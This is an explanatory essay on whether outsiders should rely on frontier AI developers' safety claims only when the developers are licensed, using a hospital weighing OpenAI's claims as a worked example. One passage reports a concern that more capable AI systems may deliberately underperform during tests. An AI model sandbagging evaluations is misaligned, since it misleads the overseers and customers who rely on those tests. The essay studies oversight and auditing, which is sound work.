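# Should outsiders trust frontier AI developers' safety claims only when the developers are licensed?

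## Safety claims, those who rely on them, and the kinds of recognition

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models that are at or near the highest current level of capability. They publish statements about how dangerous their models are, what safeguards they use and what they will do if the risks grow. Customers, investors and governments act on these statements, though most of them cannot check them. Some people therefore argue that outsiders should trust a developer's claims only once an official or independent body has recognised the developer or its model. Under the strictest version of this argument, the developer must have a licence. "Licence", "certificate" and "audit" mean different things, but the debate often mixes them up.

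A hospital deciding whether to let its doctors use ChatGPT on patient records has several safety claims from OpenAI to consider. In September 2026 OpenAI connected its hospital version of ChatGPT to Epic, an electronic health record system. Doctors can now ask what has changed since a patient's last visit and get a summary drawn from the chart. OpenAI reported in *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) that physicians had evaluated the tool on 27 clinical uses, including medication review and handoff summaries. Across 4,363 ratings, they judged 99.1% of responses safe. When the product launched in January, OpenAI (2026) also told hospitals that it does not train models on the content they share, and that physicians had led several rounds of red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail). Seven hospital groups have signed on as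 launch partners.

A hospital in this position is a *relying party*, meaning a customer, business partner, investor, insurer or government that acts on a developer's safety claim. (Most people would say "third party", but in auditing that term means the auditor.) Relying parties differ a good deal in what they can find out for themselves. UCSF Health, a pilot partner for the Epic connection, says it is asking frontline teams to validate the tool in practice. A small rural hospital may have nobody to spare for that.

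### What a developer may say

The 99.1% figure is a factual claim about a model that a test can confirm or refute. A hospital could have its own physicians rate the model's answers for the same 27 uses and compare the results. It would first have to settle some points that OpenAI's announcement leaves open, such as what counts as "safe". It would also want to know whether the failures (about 40, if the percentage counts ratings) cluster in one use, such as medication review, where a mistake could do serious harm.

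Even a good test covers only the version tested. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside scrutiny of developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them, so an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They also expect more capable systems to be more likely to underperform on purpose during tests. Such underperformance matters more for a claim that a model cannot help build a weapon than for one about chart summaries.

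OpenAI's statement that it does not train on hospital content is about the company's practices, so questioning the chatbot cannot settle whether it is true. The evidence is in training data, source code, access logs, the minutes of decisions, and the memories of the staff who made them. Hospitals do not get access to this evidence, but a few outside assessors do. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four of them, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will receive saved copies of models from partway through training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, as needed for each assessment, and will be able to talk to the engineers responsible.

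Many of the most important safety claims are about practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, for instance, describes how the company contains models in sealed-off computing environments during research and monitors them while its own staff use them. Customers see neither stage. As Brundage and colleagues argue, publishing more would help only up to a point, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many of the details confidential and outsiders need expert judgement to interpret the rest.

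Some safety claims are promises about future conduct. At ChatGPT's fourth anniversary in late November 2026, OpenAI published an essay on human control of AI. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the essay concludes the company would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. No test or record can confirm this today, because OpenAI has not yet faced that choice. A relying party has only indirect evidence, such as whether the company kept earlier promises and what it would lose by breaking this one.

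A company can withdraw a promise before it comes due, which is easier to overlook than breaking it. Some statements about the future leave room for this from the start. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue certain frontier training runs. It calls full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation, an "aspirational north star", and it expects its guidelines to change. This is candid, but it gives a relying party little to hold the company to.

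A *safety claim* is a statement of fact about a model or a company's practices, and a *safety commitment* is a promise about future conduct. A *frontier AI framework*, the document in which a developer sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, usually contains both. The sentence "We do not train on your content" describes a present practice, but a hospital that signs a contract for several years will also take it as a promise. Records can confirm the practice, while hospitals rely on the contract for the promise. Joel Klein, the chief digital and information officer of the New Jersey hospital system Hackensack Meridian Health, says in TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification* that the system protects patient data through contractual restrictions on its vendors.

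### Forms of recognition

The table lists the forms of recognition from weakest to strongest. It starts with self-declaration, where only the developer passes judgement.

| Form | Who judges | What the judge examines | Is it illegal to act without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The developer | Its own models and practices | No, unless a law requires publication |
| Registration | Nobody; an authority receives a filing | Nothing about safety | Yes, where a law requires registration |
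| Audit | An outside auditor | The developer's claims, systems or practices | Usually not; a few laws require audits |
| Certification | A certifying body | Whether a company or product meets a standard | No |
| Release approval | A government | One particular model | Yes, where the law requires consent before release |
| Licence | A licensing authority | Whether the developer may carry on the activity at all | Yes, and the authority can refuse or withdraw it |

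The order is rough, because recognition with more legal force does not necessarily involve closer scrutiny. A state can require a developer to register without examining any of its models, whereas a voluntary audit can include a review of the developer's training records.

Self-declaration can be a legal duty. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS of nine American, European and industry schemes up to June 2026, found that all nine call on developers to assess risks, take measures against them and publish a safety protocol, which the developers still write themselves. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a summer 2026 paper by the advocacy group ARI, no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately.

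New York's RAISE Act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to register with the state by 1 January 2027, but registration is not a finding that a developer's models are safe. The law applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, wherever they are headquartered, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The state may take action against developers that fail to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, and a new state research centre will help to review the safety frameworks that companies submit.

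An audit involves judgement. Brundage and colleagues separate two activities within it. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation means measuring the properties of a system or an organisation, for example against a standard. An auditor does one or both and then reports the findings. These may be damning, so a relying party learns very little from knowing only that a developer "has had an audit". Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide to the new duties.

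A certificate adds a verdict, and how far it supports a safety claim depends on what it covers. In June 2026 the Joint Commission (2026), a non-profit body that sets standards for American hospitals, launched a voluntary certificate for the responsible use of AI. In July, Hackensack Meridian became the first health system to earn it. According to *Hackensack Meridian 1st system to earn Joint Commission AI certification*, in Becker's Hospital Review, the assessors looked at governance, data safeguards, bias, performance monitoring, openness towards patients and staff training. The Joint Commission states that it does not certify AI products or tools. A patient may reasonably take the certificate as a sign that the hospital handles AI with care, but it doesn't support OpenAI's 99.1% figure.

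Release approval and licensing both let a government refuse permission. Under release approval, a developer must seek permission for each model. A licence covers the company's continuing activity, so the authority can threaten the whole business if the company's conduct deteriorates. A scheme can include both. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed federal charters for AI companies, modelled on those of national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that companies would have to renew the charter every ten years and would also need federal approval before releasing a high-risk system. Her plan is an outline, and nobody has introduced it as a bill.

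China's rules do not fit neatly into any row. The requirement is called a filing (*bei'an*), but for services to the public it works much like a release approval. Companies must register large language models and generative AI services with regulators before offering them to the public (*Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator for use on tablets*, 2026). A full filing usually has to describe the model's origin, training data, safety measures and risk controls, according to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a legal guide for businesses. A lighter procedure covers applications that only call a model already on file. Since April 2026 regulators have singled out unfiled services for enforcement.

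China's filing procedure for generative AI services does not cover a model that a company uses only internally. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of new filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the procedure is aimed at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. These concerns are quite different from the catastrophic risks that a frontier AI framework addresses. By 31 October 2026, the regulator had 1,245 services on file and another 955 applications under a lighter procedure.

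*Accreditation* belongs outside the table because it applies to those who assess developers: an official body declares that an auditor or certifier is competent and independent. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke this status. In American health care, however, "accreditation" usually means the Joint Commission's recognition of a hospital. The licences in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, are for organisations that would assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A headline about "AI licensing" may therefore concern assessors rather than developers.

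### What "only when licensed" can mean

A relying party trusts a claim when it acts on the claim without checking it independently. A licence can affect that decision in three ways.

If a licence is a *necessary* condition for trust, a relying party trusts no claim from an unlicensed developer, even one backed by an excellent audit. If a licence is a *sufficient* condition, a relying party such as a hospital can trust a licensed developer's claims without asking further questions. It is possible to hold either view without the other. "Trust developers only when they are licensed" states the necessary condition, but listeners easily hear the sufficient one as well. A licensed company whose safeguards turn out not to work is a counterexample to sufficiency but not to necessity. An unlicensed company whose claims prove true counts against necessity if outsiders could have had the evidence for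 those claims at the time.

The remaining possibility is that a licence is one piece of *evidence* among others. Its weight then depends on how much more often developers with true claims obtain one than developers with false claims do:

odds after seeing the licence = odds before × P(licence | claim true) ÷ P(licence | claim false)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of developers with true safety claims get a licence, as do 30% of those with false ones. A licence then triples the odds that a developer's claim is true, so a hospital that was 50% confident in the claim should become 75% confident. If the authority instead licenses 85% of developers with false claims, the hospital's confidence should rise only to about 51%. The hospital also has to do this calculation separately for each claim, because an authority that examined a developer's defences against cyberattack has learned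 little about whether the developer's AI leaves drug allergies out of chart summaries.

### The position in December 2026

No US federal or state law requires a licence to develop frontier AI. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to their models. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), notes that the order imposes no licensing or preclearance, and Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* quotes a clause that denies any authority to create a mandatory scheme. The administration nonetheless held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI that month, which ARI calls de facto licensing. An accord that company leaders signed with Trump in September is also voluntary. Several bills are before Congress,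 but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that there was no clear consensus on what a final law would contain. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act has outlined a new version but has not released the full text.

Other governments are moving towards compulsory duties, but mostly not towards licensing. The text of the European Union's AI Act does not mandate outside evaluations, according to CSIS. Australia announced on 10 November that it would legislate safety duties and create a regulator for frontier AI, though Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is no draft law yet. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the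 British government has tabled a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing.

No American frontier developer can obtain a statutory licence today, so a relying party that insisted on one would have to reject every such developer's unchecked safety claims, however careful the developer. A hospital with this rule could still use ChatGPT, but it could rely only on what it had verified itself. A relying party that treated a licence as evidence would learn nothing from its absence, because developers lack one whether their claims are true or false.

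## The argument for relying only on licensed developers

The argument for relying only on licensed developers starts from the claims that outsiders cannot check, such as OpenAI's statement that it does not train on hospitals' content. In full, it runs as follows:

1. Relying parties cannot check most safety claims for themselves.
2. Developers gain by overstating how safe their models are, and too little else restrains them.
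3. A licensing body can check what outsiders cannot, and it does.
4. A licence therefore separates true claims from false ones well.
5. Relying on a false claim costs more than forgoing a true one.

Therefore, relying parties should rely on safety claims only when they come from licensed developers.

The conclusion is about reliance, which requires less than trust in the everyday sense. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), illustrated the difference with a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned some of the food. People with nowhere else to go may keep buying there, counting on new security guards to frighten off the poisoner and on the shopkeeper's wish to protect his profits. Trusting the shopkeeper would mean counting on his good will towards them. Baier adds that only people we trust can betray us. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as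 a clock, might have been disappointed if he had slept in, but they could not have accused him of betrayal.

A hospital can rely on a licensed developer without assuming the developer has any good will. It may simply expect the developer to behave because the authority could shut it down. Whether a company can have good will at all is a harder question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats trust between persons as the dominant case and trust in groups and institutions as a separate topic. The argument for licensing can leave the question open because it needs only a thin notion of trust. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical model of AI users and developers, defines trust as checking less often when checks are costly. In that sense, a hospital trusts a developer's data policy if it acts on the policy without checking it.

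### Why outsiders need someone else to check

The first premise can be true even if outsiders can check many of the developers' safety claims. It requires only that they lack the access, skill or budget to check most of the claims their decisions depend on.

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that everyone who lives among specialists has to rely on claims they cannot check. He believed that relativity physics was correct, although he could not read the books that support it and suspected he never would. He still thought his belief was reasonable, because a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons. Someone who insisted on checking everything personally would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Even experts depend on one another within their own field. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would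 not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number.

A hospital can reasonably take an expert's word on AI, but the people who know most about a frontier model usually work for the company that sells it. Hardwig says a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome or is not acting in good faith. He thinks bias matters less among experts, because they can test a colleague's arguments and will discover the bias. A hospital can't test a developer's arguments in this way.

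The second premise, about incentives, gives relying parties this reason to refuse. It holds only if developers gain from sounding safer than they are, for instance by winning customers or heading off regulation, and if pressures such as lawsuits, rivals, disaffected staff and concern for reputation are together too weak to keep them honest. If courts reliably punished false claims, a developer might want to exaggerate but decide against it.

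A developer can overstate safety without lying. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a paper on how laypeople can choose between rival experts, points out that interests can distort sincere opinions. He cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may mostly sponsor research on drugs they expect to do well. A doctor who saw only the companies' studies would still be right to discount them somewhat.

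Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to judge experts: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" (including the bodies that award credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. He thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a statement that only experts can assess today may become one that anybody can assess later. For example, only an astronomer can now say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens.

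A hospital can similarly learn whether chart summaries are reliable by using them and watching for mistakes. But if a developer claims that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, the proof that the claim is false might be an attack. Anyone relying on that claim cannot wait for a track record, so the appraisals of meta-experts matter more. A licensing authority would be one such meta-expert.

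### What the licensing body has to do

The third premise is true only if the authority has legal power to see training records and interview staff, people who can interpret what they find, and enough independence to refuse a powerful company. It must also use its powers. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova et al., 2024) models a population of users, AI developers and regulators who copy whichever strategies are working for their peers. In the simplest version, enforcing the rules costs regulators money and brings them nothing extra, so they always do better by skimping on enforcement, however severe the punishment for unsafe developers. Real regulators also have professional pride and a fear of scandal, but the premise depends on their having some such motive to enforce the rules.

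The hospital still depends on experts when it consults an authority. In one of Hardwig's examples, a patient who asks several doctors about a cardiologist has only extended and refined that dependence. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her first BBC Reith Lecture, *Spreading Suspicion* (2002), that a longer chain of guarantees is no better unless it ends in a trusted source. A hospital that relies on a developer because of its licence therefore needs some reason to rely on the authority that issued it.

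The authority must also be able to disagree with the developer. Goldman describes a "non-discriminating reflector", someone who is just as likely to agree with another person's opinion when it is false as when it is true. Such a person's agreement adds no evidence. Suppose an authority reads only the safety reports that developers write about themselves, and approves 80% of applicants whose reports are true and 80% of those whose reports are false. Although it rejects one applicant in five, its licence gives the hospital no more reason to believe a developer's report.

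The fourth premise requires a licence to separate true claims from false ones well, which means that most developers with true claims can get it and most with false claims cannot. A profession can have many credentials without meeting this standard. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes's 1994 critique of the mental health profession, where credentials are common but, in Goldman's reading, the scientific evidence leaves practitioners' real expertise very much in doubt.

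The authority needs to identify both trustworthy and untrustworthy developers correctly, because a licence is meant to do more than make people more trusting. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill calls more trust a stupid aim. She wants people to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the untrustworthy, by judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. Her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* gives an example of each mistake: investors entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, while some parents refused the MMR vaccine because they mistakenly believed it was riskier than measles. A hospital can likewise adopt an unsafe model or turn down a safe and useful one.

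### How much a licence should raise confidence

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 developers each claim that their systems never retain patient data, and that 70 of the claims are true. A hospital that knows nothing else should give each claim a 0.7 chance of being true. All 100 developers then apply for a licence.

If 70 of 100 developers make true safety claims, a lax authority that licenses 90% of them and 50% of the other 30 will license 63 developers with true claims and 15 with false ones. The chance that a licensed developer's claim is true is then 63 out of 78, or about 0.81. A strict authority that also licenses 90% of the developers with true claims, but only 10% of the others, will license only three with false claims, which raises the chance to 63 out of 66, or about 0.95.

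| Authority | Licensed, claim true | Licensed, claim false | Chance the claim is true if licensed | Chance the claim is true if refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 63 | 15 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Strict | 63 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.21 |

In both cases, refusal of a licence is evidence against a developer. Where no licence is available, as in the United States today, lacking one is no evidence either way, so the chance stays at 0.7.

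A voluntary licence falls in between. If only half of the developers applied to the strict authority, regardless of whether their claims were true, the chance for a developer without a licence would be about 0.57. Many developers would lack a licence only because they had not applied.

Hardwig would object to calling the licence evidence that the claim is true. In his view, a layperson's reasons for believing an expert show only that the expert knows the subject and add nothing to the case for what the expert believes. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, agrees that people depend on experts but rejects this part of Hardwig's view. The hospital doesn't need to settle the dispute before acting, because on either view it has good reason to be more confident once a discriminating authority has examined the claim.

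### How confident a relying party needs to be

Whether 0.81 or 0.95 is good enough depends on what the hospital stands to gain and lose. Let *p* be the chance that the claim is true, *B* the hospital's gain if it relies on the claim and the claim is true, and *L* its loss if it relies on the claim and the claim is false. Both are measured against not relying on the claim at all. On average, the hospital comes out ahead by relying if

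*pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*

Adding *pL* to both sides gives *p*(*L* + *B*) > *L*, so the hospital should rely on the claim when

*p* > *L* ÷ (*L* + *B*)

The same threshold appears in the model by Alalawi and colleagues, where users gain from adopting a risky technology only if a large enough share of developers build it safely.

Suppose the hospital would lose nine times as much from relying on a false claim as it would gain from relying on a true one, so that *L* = 9 and *B* = 1. The threshold is then 0.9. The unchecked claim, at 0.7, and the claim with a lax licence, at 0.81, both fall short, and only the claim with a strict licence meets it. If *L* and *B* are equal, the threshold drops to 0.5, and the hospital can rely on the unchecked claim even if it has no licensing scheme to consult.

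The fifth premise is therefore too weak. The loss from a false claim can exceed the gain from a true one without making a licence necessary. If the loss *L* is twice the gain *B*, the threshold is about 0.67, and the unchecked claim still meets it. With these numbers, the hospital should reject an unchecked claim only if the loss is more than 2.3 times the gain. A lax licence can change the decision only if the loss is between 2.3 and 4.2 times the gain. If the loss is more than 21 times the gain, even the strict licence is not enough.

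As the stakes rise, the case for requiring a licence gets stronger, but a licence alone becomes less sufficient. Even one hospital may need different rules for different uses. If it wants a model to draft appointment reminders, a false claim about accuracy will cause some annoyance and a few missed visits, but in medication review a similar false claim could kill a patient. When a government wants to know whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, the loss from trusting a false claim may be thousands of times larger than the gain from trusting a true one. An authority that is wrong about three of its 66 licensed developers cannot offer nearly enough assurance for that decision.

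A customer's threshold for relying on a developer's claims also depends on whose losses the customer counts. A hospital that counts only its own losses leaves out some of the harm to patients, and a company that buys access to a dangerous model may ignore the harm to strangers altogether. Both will set their thresholds too low. This is a reason for governments to set some of the conditions for reliance instead of leaving each customer to decide alone.

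The five premises don't fully support the word "only" in the conclusion. To raise its confidence in the claim from 0.7 to 0.9, the hospital needs evidence that is about 3.9 times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false. The strict licence is nine times as likely, but a thorough audit, or a contract under which the developer would pay heavily for a false statement, might also reach 3.9. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that relying parties can get no other evidence that is strong enough.

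However, a well-run licensing scheme would make the strict rule more reasonable even at modest stakes. With *L* equal to *B*, the hospital can accept an unchecked claim, at 0.7, but should reject one from a developer the strict authority has refused, at 0.21. If nearly every developer applied for a license, "rely only on licensed developers" would be sound advice. If only half applied, an unlicensed developer's claim would still pass the threshold, at 0.57, and the hospital would miss out on a worthwhile product by following the strict rule.

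Where no licensing scheme exists, the case for the rule is much weaker. O'Neill argued in the same Reith Lecture that people cannot rationally withhold trust just because they lack guarantees. The calculation for the hospital with equal stakes supports this. With *L* = 9, however, the hospital should reject the unchecked claim because 0.7 is too low, whether or not anyone issues licences.

### Why keep a strict rule anyway

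A supporter of the strict rule can accept all of this and still prefer the rule to judging each case separately. Nobody knows the true values of *p*, *L* and *B*, and a hospital's estimates would depend partly on what the developer's sales staff had told it. But even a small rural hospital with no AI specialists could look up a licence in a public register within minutes.

The rule also makes it harder for developers to talk buyers into exceptions. Goldman warns that quick and smooth answers can make a skilled debater seem better informed than he is. A hospital that judges each developer on its merits will hear many fluent explanations of why a particular model should be an exception. Because the developer knows far more about the model, the hospital may be unable to find the flaw in a bad explanation. If the hospital's policy is to refuse all unlicensed models, sales staff have much less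 opportunity to persuade it this way.

A large developer loses almost no revenue if a single hospital refuses unlicensed models, but if insurers, banks and governments also refused them, developers would have a strong commercial reason to seek a licence. They might even press for a licensing scheme where none existed.

Alalawi and colleagues modelled what happens when users have information about regulators' reputations. Regulators in the model receive funding only when people adopt the technology, so users who would not trust an AI system under a bad regulator gave regulators an incentive to regulate well. This could lead to effective regulation, safe development and full trust if enforcement was cheap. But when enforcement cost more than the funding it protected, regulators lost that incentive, and users' insistence on effective regulation reduced adoption even where they would have gained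 from an imperfect product.

The users in that model respond to how well the regulator does its job. But a hospital that follows the strict rule checks only whether the developer has a licence, so the developer is rewarded for getting one whether or not its models become safer.

O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, describes the same problem in British public services. Schools have a reason to choose an exam board that sets easier papers, even when its syllabus is worse. Hospitals have a reason to concentrate on the procedures that cut waiting lists fastest, even when other patients need treatment more. O'Neill also mentions a midwife who complained that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby. Similarly, a frontier developer could tune its models to the authority's tests, or move its best safety researchers onto licence applications.

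This changes the worked example, because the share of false claims that the strict authority passes is not fixed at 10%. As more customers insist on a licence, a developer with a false claim can afford to spend more on getting one. If half of such developers eventually succeed, the strict authority will be passing as many false claims as the lax one, and the chance that a licensed developer's claim is true will have fallen from 0.95 to 0.81. The hospital, which stands to lose nine times what it might gain, will lose on average by relying on licensed developers once the authority passes more than about 23% of false claims, or seven of the 30. It may not notice, because the register will look the same as before.

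Relying parties could protect themselves by continuing to check some claims. In the model by Bashir and colleagues, one type of user monitors a developer closely until it has behaved well several times in a row, then checks only occasionally, and resumes close monitoring if it catches the developer misbehaving. AI becomes both safe and widely used when the penalty for unsafe development exceeds the extra cost of safety and users can still manage at least occasional checks. Neither regulation alone nor blind trust is enough to produce this result. The model is highly simplified and can't be used to work out how often a real hospital should check. But it does count against treating a licence as a reason to stop checking altogether, even though being able to stop is much of the strict rule's appeal to a hospital with no staff to spare.

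The authority could also make its licence harder to game by relying on assessors' judgement rather than a fixed list of tests. O'Neill favours independent judgement by people with the time and experience to assess the evidence, and she doubts that stock performance indicators can replace it. Assessors who can follow up anything that looks odd would be harder for a developer to prepare for. However, outsiders would find it harder to check the assessors' work. A hospital could easily look up whether a developer had a licence, but with no published test to examine, it would struggle to tell whether the authority was letting through 10% of false claims or 50%.

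## How well developers' unverified claims and promises have held up

The hospital in the worked example gave each unchecked claim a 0.7 chance of being true, but that number was invented. The developers' record since 2023 is the obvious place to look for a better one, though it is fuller for commitments than for claims of fact. Companies have made written commitments to several governments, and researchers have later checked whether the companies kept them. Outsiders tend to learn that a claim of fact was false only after an accident or when the company corrects itself.

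### Promises to the White House and at Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, for instance, to red-team their models, to report publicly on the models' capabilities and limits, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item independently, agreed on about 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

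The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI met 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Apple 13%. The average is a poor guide to frontier developers because it includes companies such as Adobe and Salesforce. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and only Anthropic documented a programme for detecting threats from insiders. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% is possible if 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks.)

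Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public document, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its commitment. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The scores can also be too generous. Companies that don't produce audio or images received full marks for the commitment to watermark them. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

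A more basic problem for outsiders is that a company earned a point when its own documents described a practice, and nobody inspected the practice. OpenAI's 83% therefore measures how much of its promise-keeping OpenAI has documented. A hospital unsure whether to believe OpenAI's documents cannot use the score to decide, because the score depends on those documents.

The promise that 16 companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 was easier to check, because anyone can look for the result on a company's website. Each was to publish a frontier AI framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. As of March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, included at least 11 companies, Meta and xAI among them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, also looked at what the frameworks contained. It found that most of the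 16 companies had fallen short on some part of the promise, according to a press release in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). It named Mistral, as well as Meta and xAI, even though those two had published frameworks. Neither METR's list nor the frameworks themselves could show whether the companies follow them.

The newest scoring, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and covers more than promises. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public information and the companies' survey answers. The table shows their grades beside the earlier White House scores for the four companies that appear in both.

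| Company | White House indicators met, end of 2024 | Overall index grade, July 2026 | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | B- | D+ |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the index) | 77% | C | B- | D |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | D+ | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The top three companies did best on sharing information and worst on existential safety, which covers their efforts against the threat from AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. Some of the low grades may reflect unanswered surveys. The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns* lists Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek as the companies that did not respond. Mistral objected that the index does not suit developers of open models, which users can download and modify. The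 survey answers that companies did give are also unverified claims. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades do not certify how safely any model performs in use.

The reviewers also looked at how promises had changed, which they could do without inside access because the old and new versions are public. They concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute also found that the same four companies gradually reversed their earlier bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026.

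### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its frontier AI framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling outruns its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures.

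Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now contains recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", rules for publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them, and an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by 26 May.

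Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because of the kind of pressure that the promise was supposed to withstand. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", and a board member wrote of no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. The rope was useful only because it held when he begged them to untie him. Likewise, a developer has little need of a promise to pause until pausing would hurt.

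Anthropic may still be right that the world would be no safer if it stopped and less careful developers carried on. But the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, warned in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* that if every company reasons this way, the result is a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them further. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, thinks Anthropic always paid too little attention to the everyday harms of its chatbot and has now dropped a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing.

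Criticism of the change reached investors on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety led the publication of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". At least 80 prominent people signed on the first day, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and the total later passed 1,000.

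The number of signatures adds little, because most signatories know Anthropic's conduct only from public sources. The range of their views adds somewhat more, because people who disagree widely about AI are unlikely to share a motive for attacking the company. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and fears that superintelligence would kill everyone, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance faster. However, some signatories, such as xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin, have worked for Anthropic's rivals.

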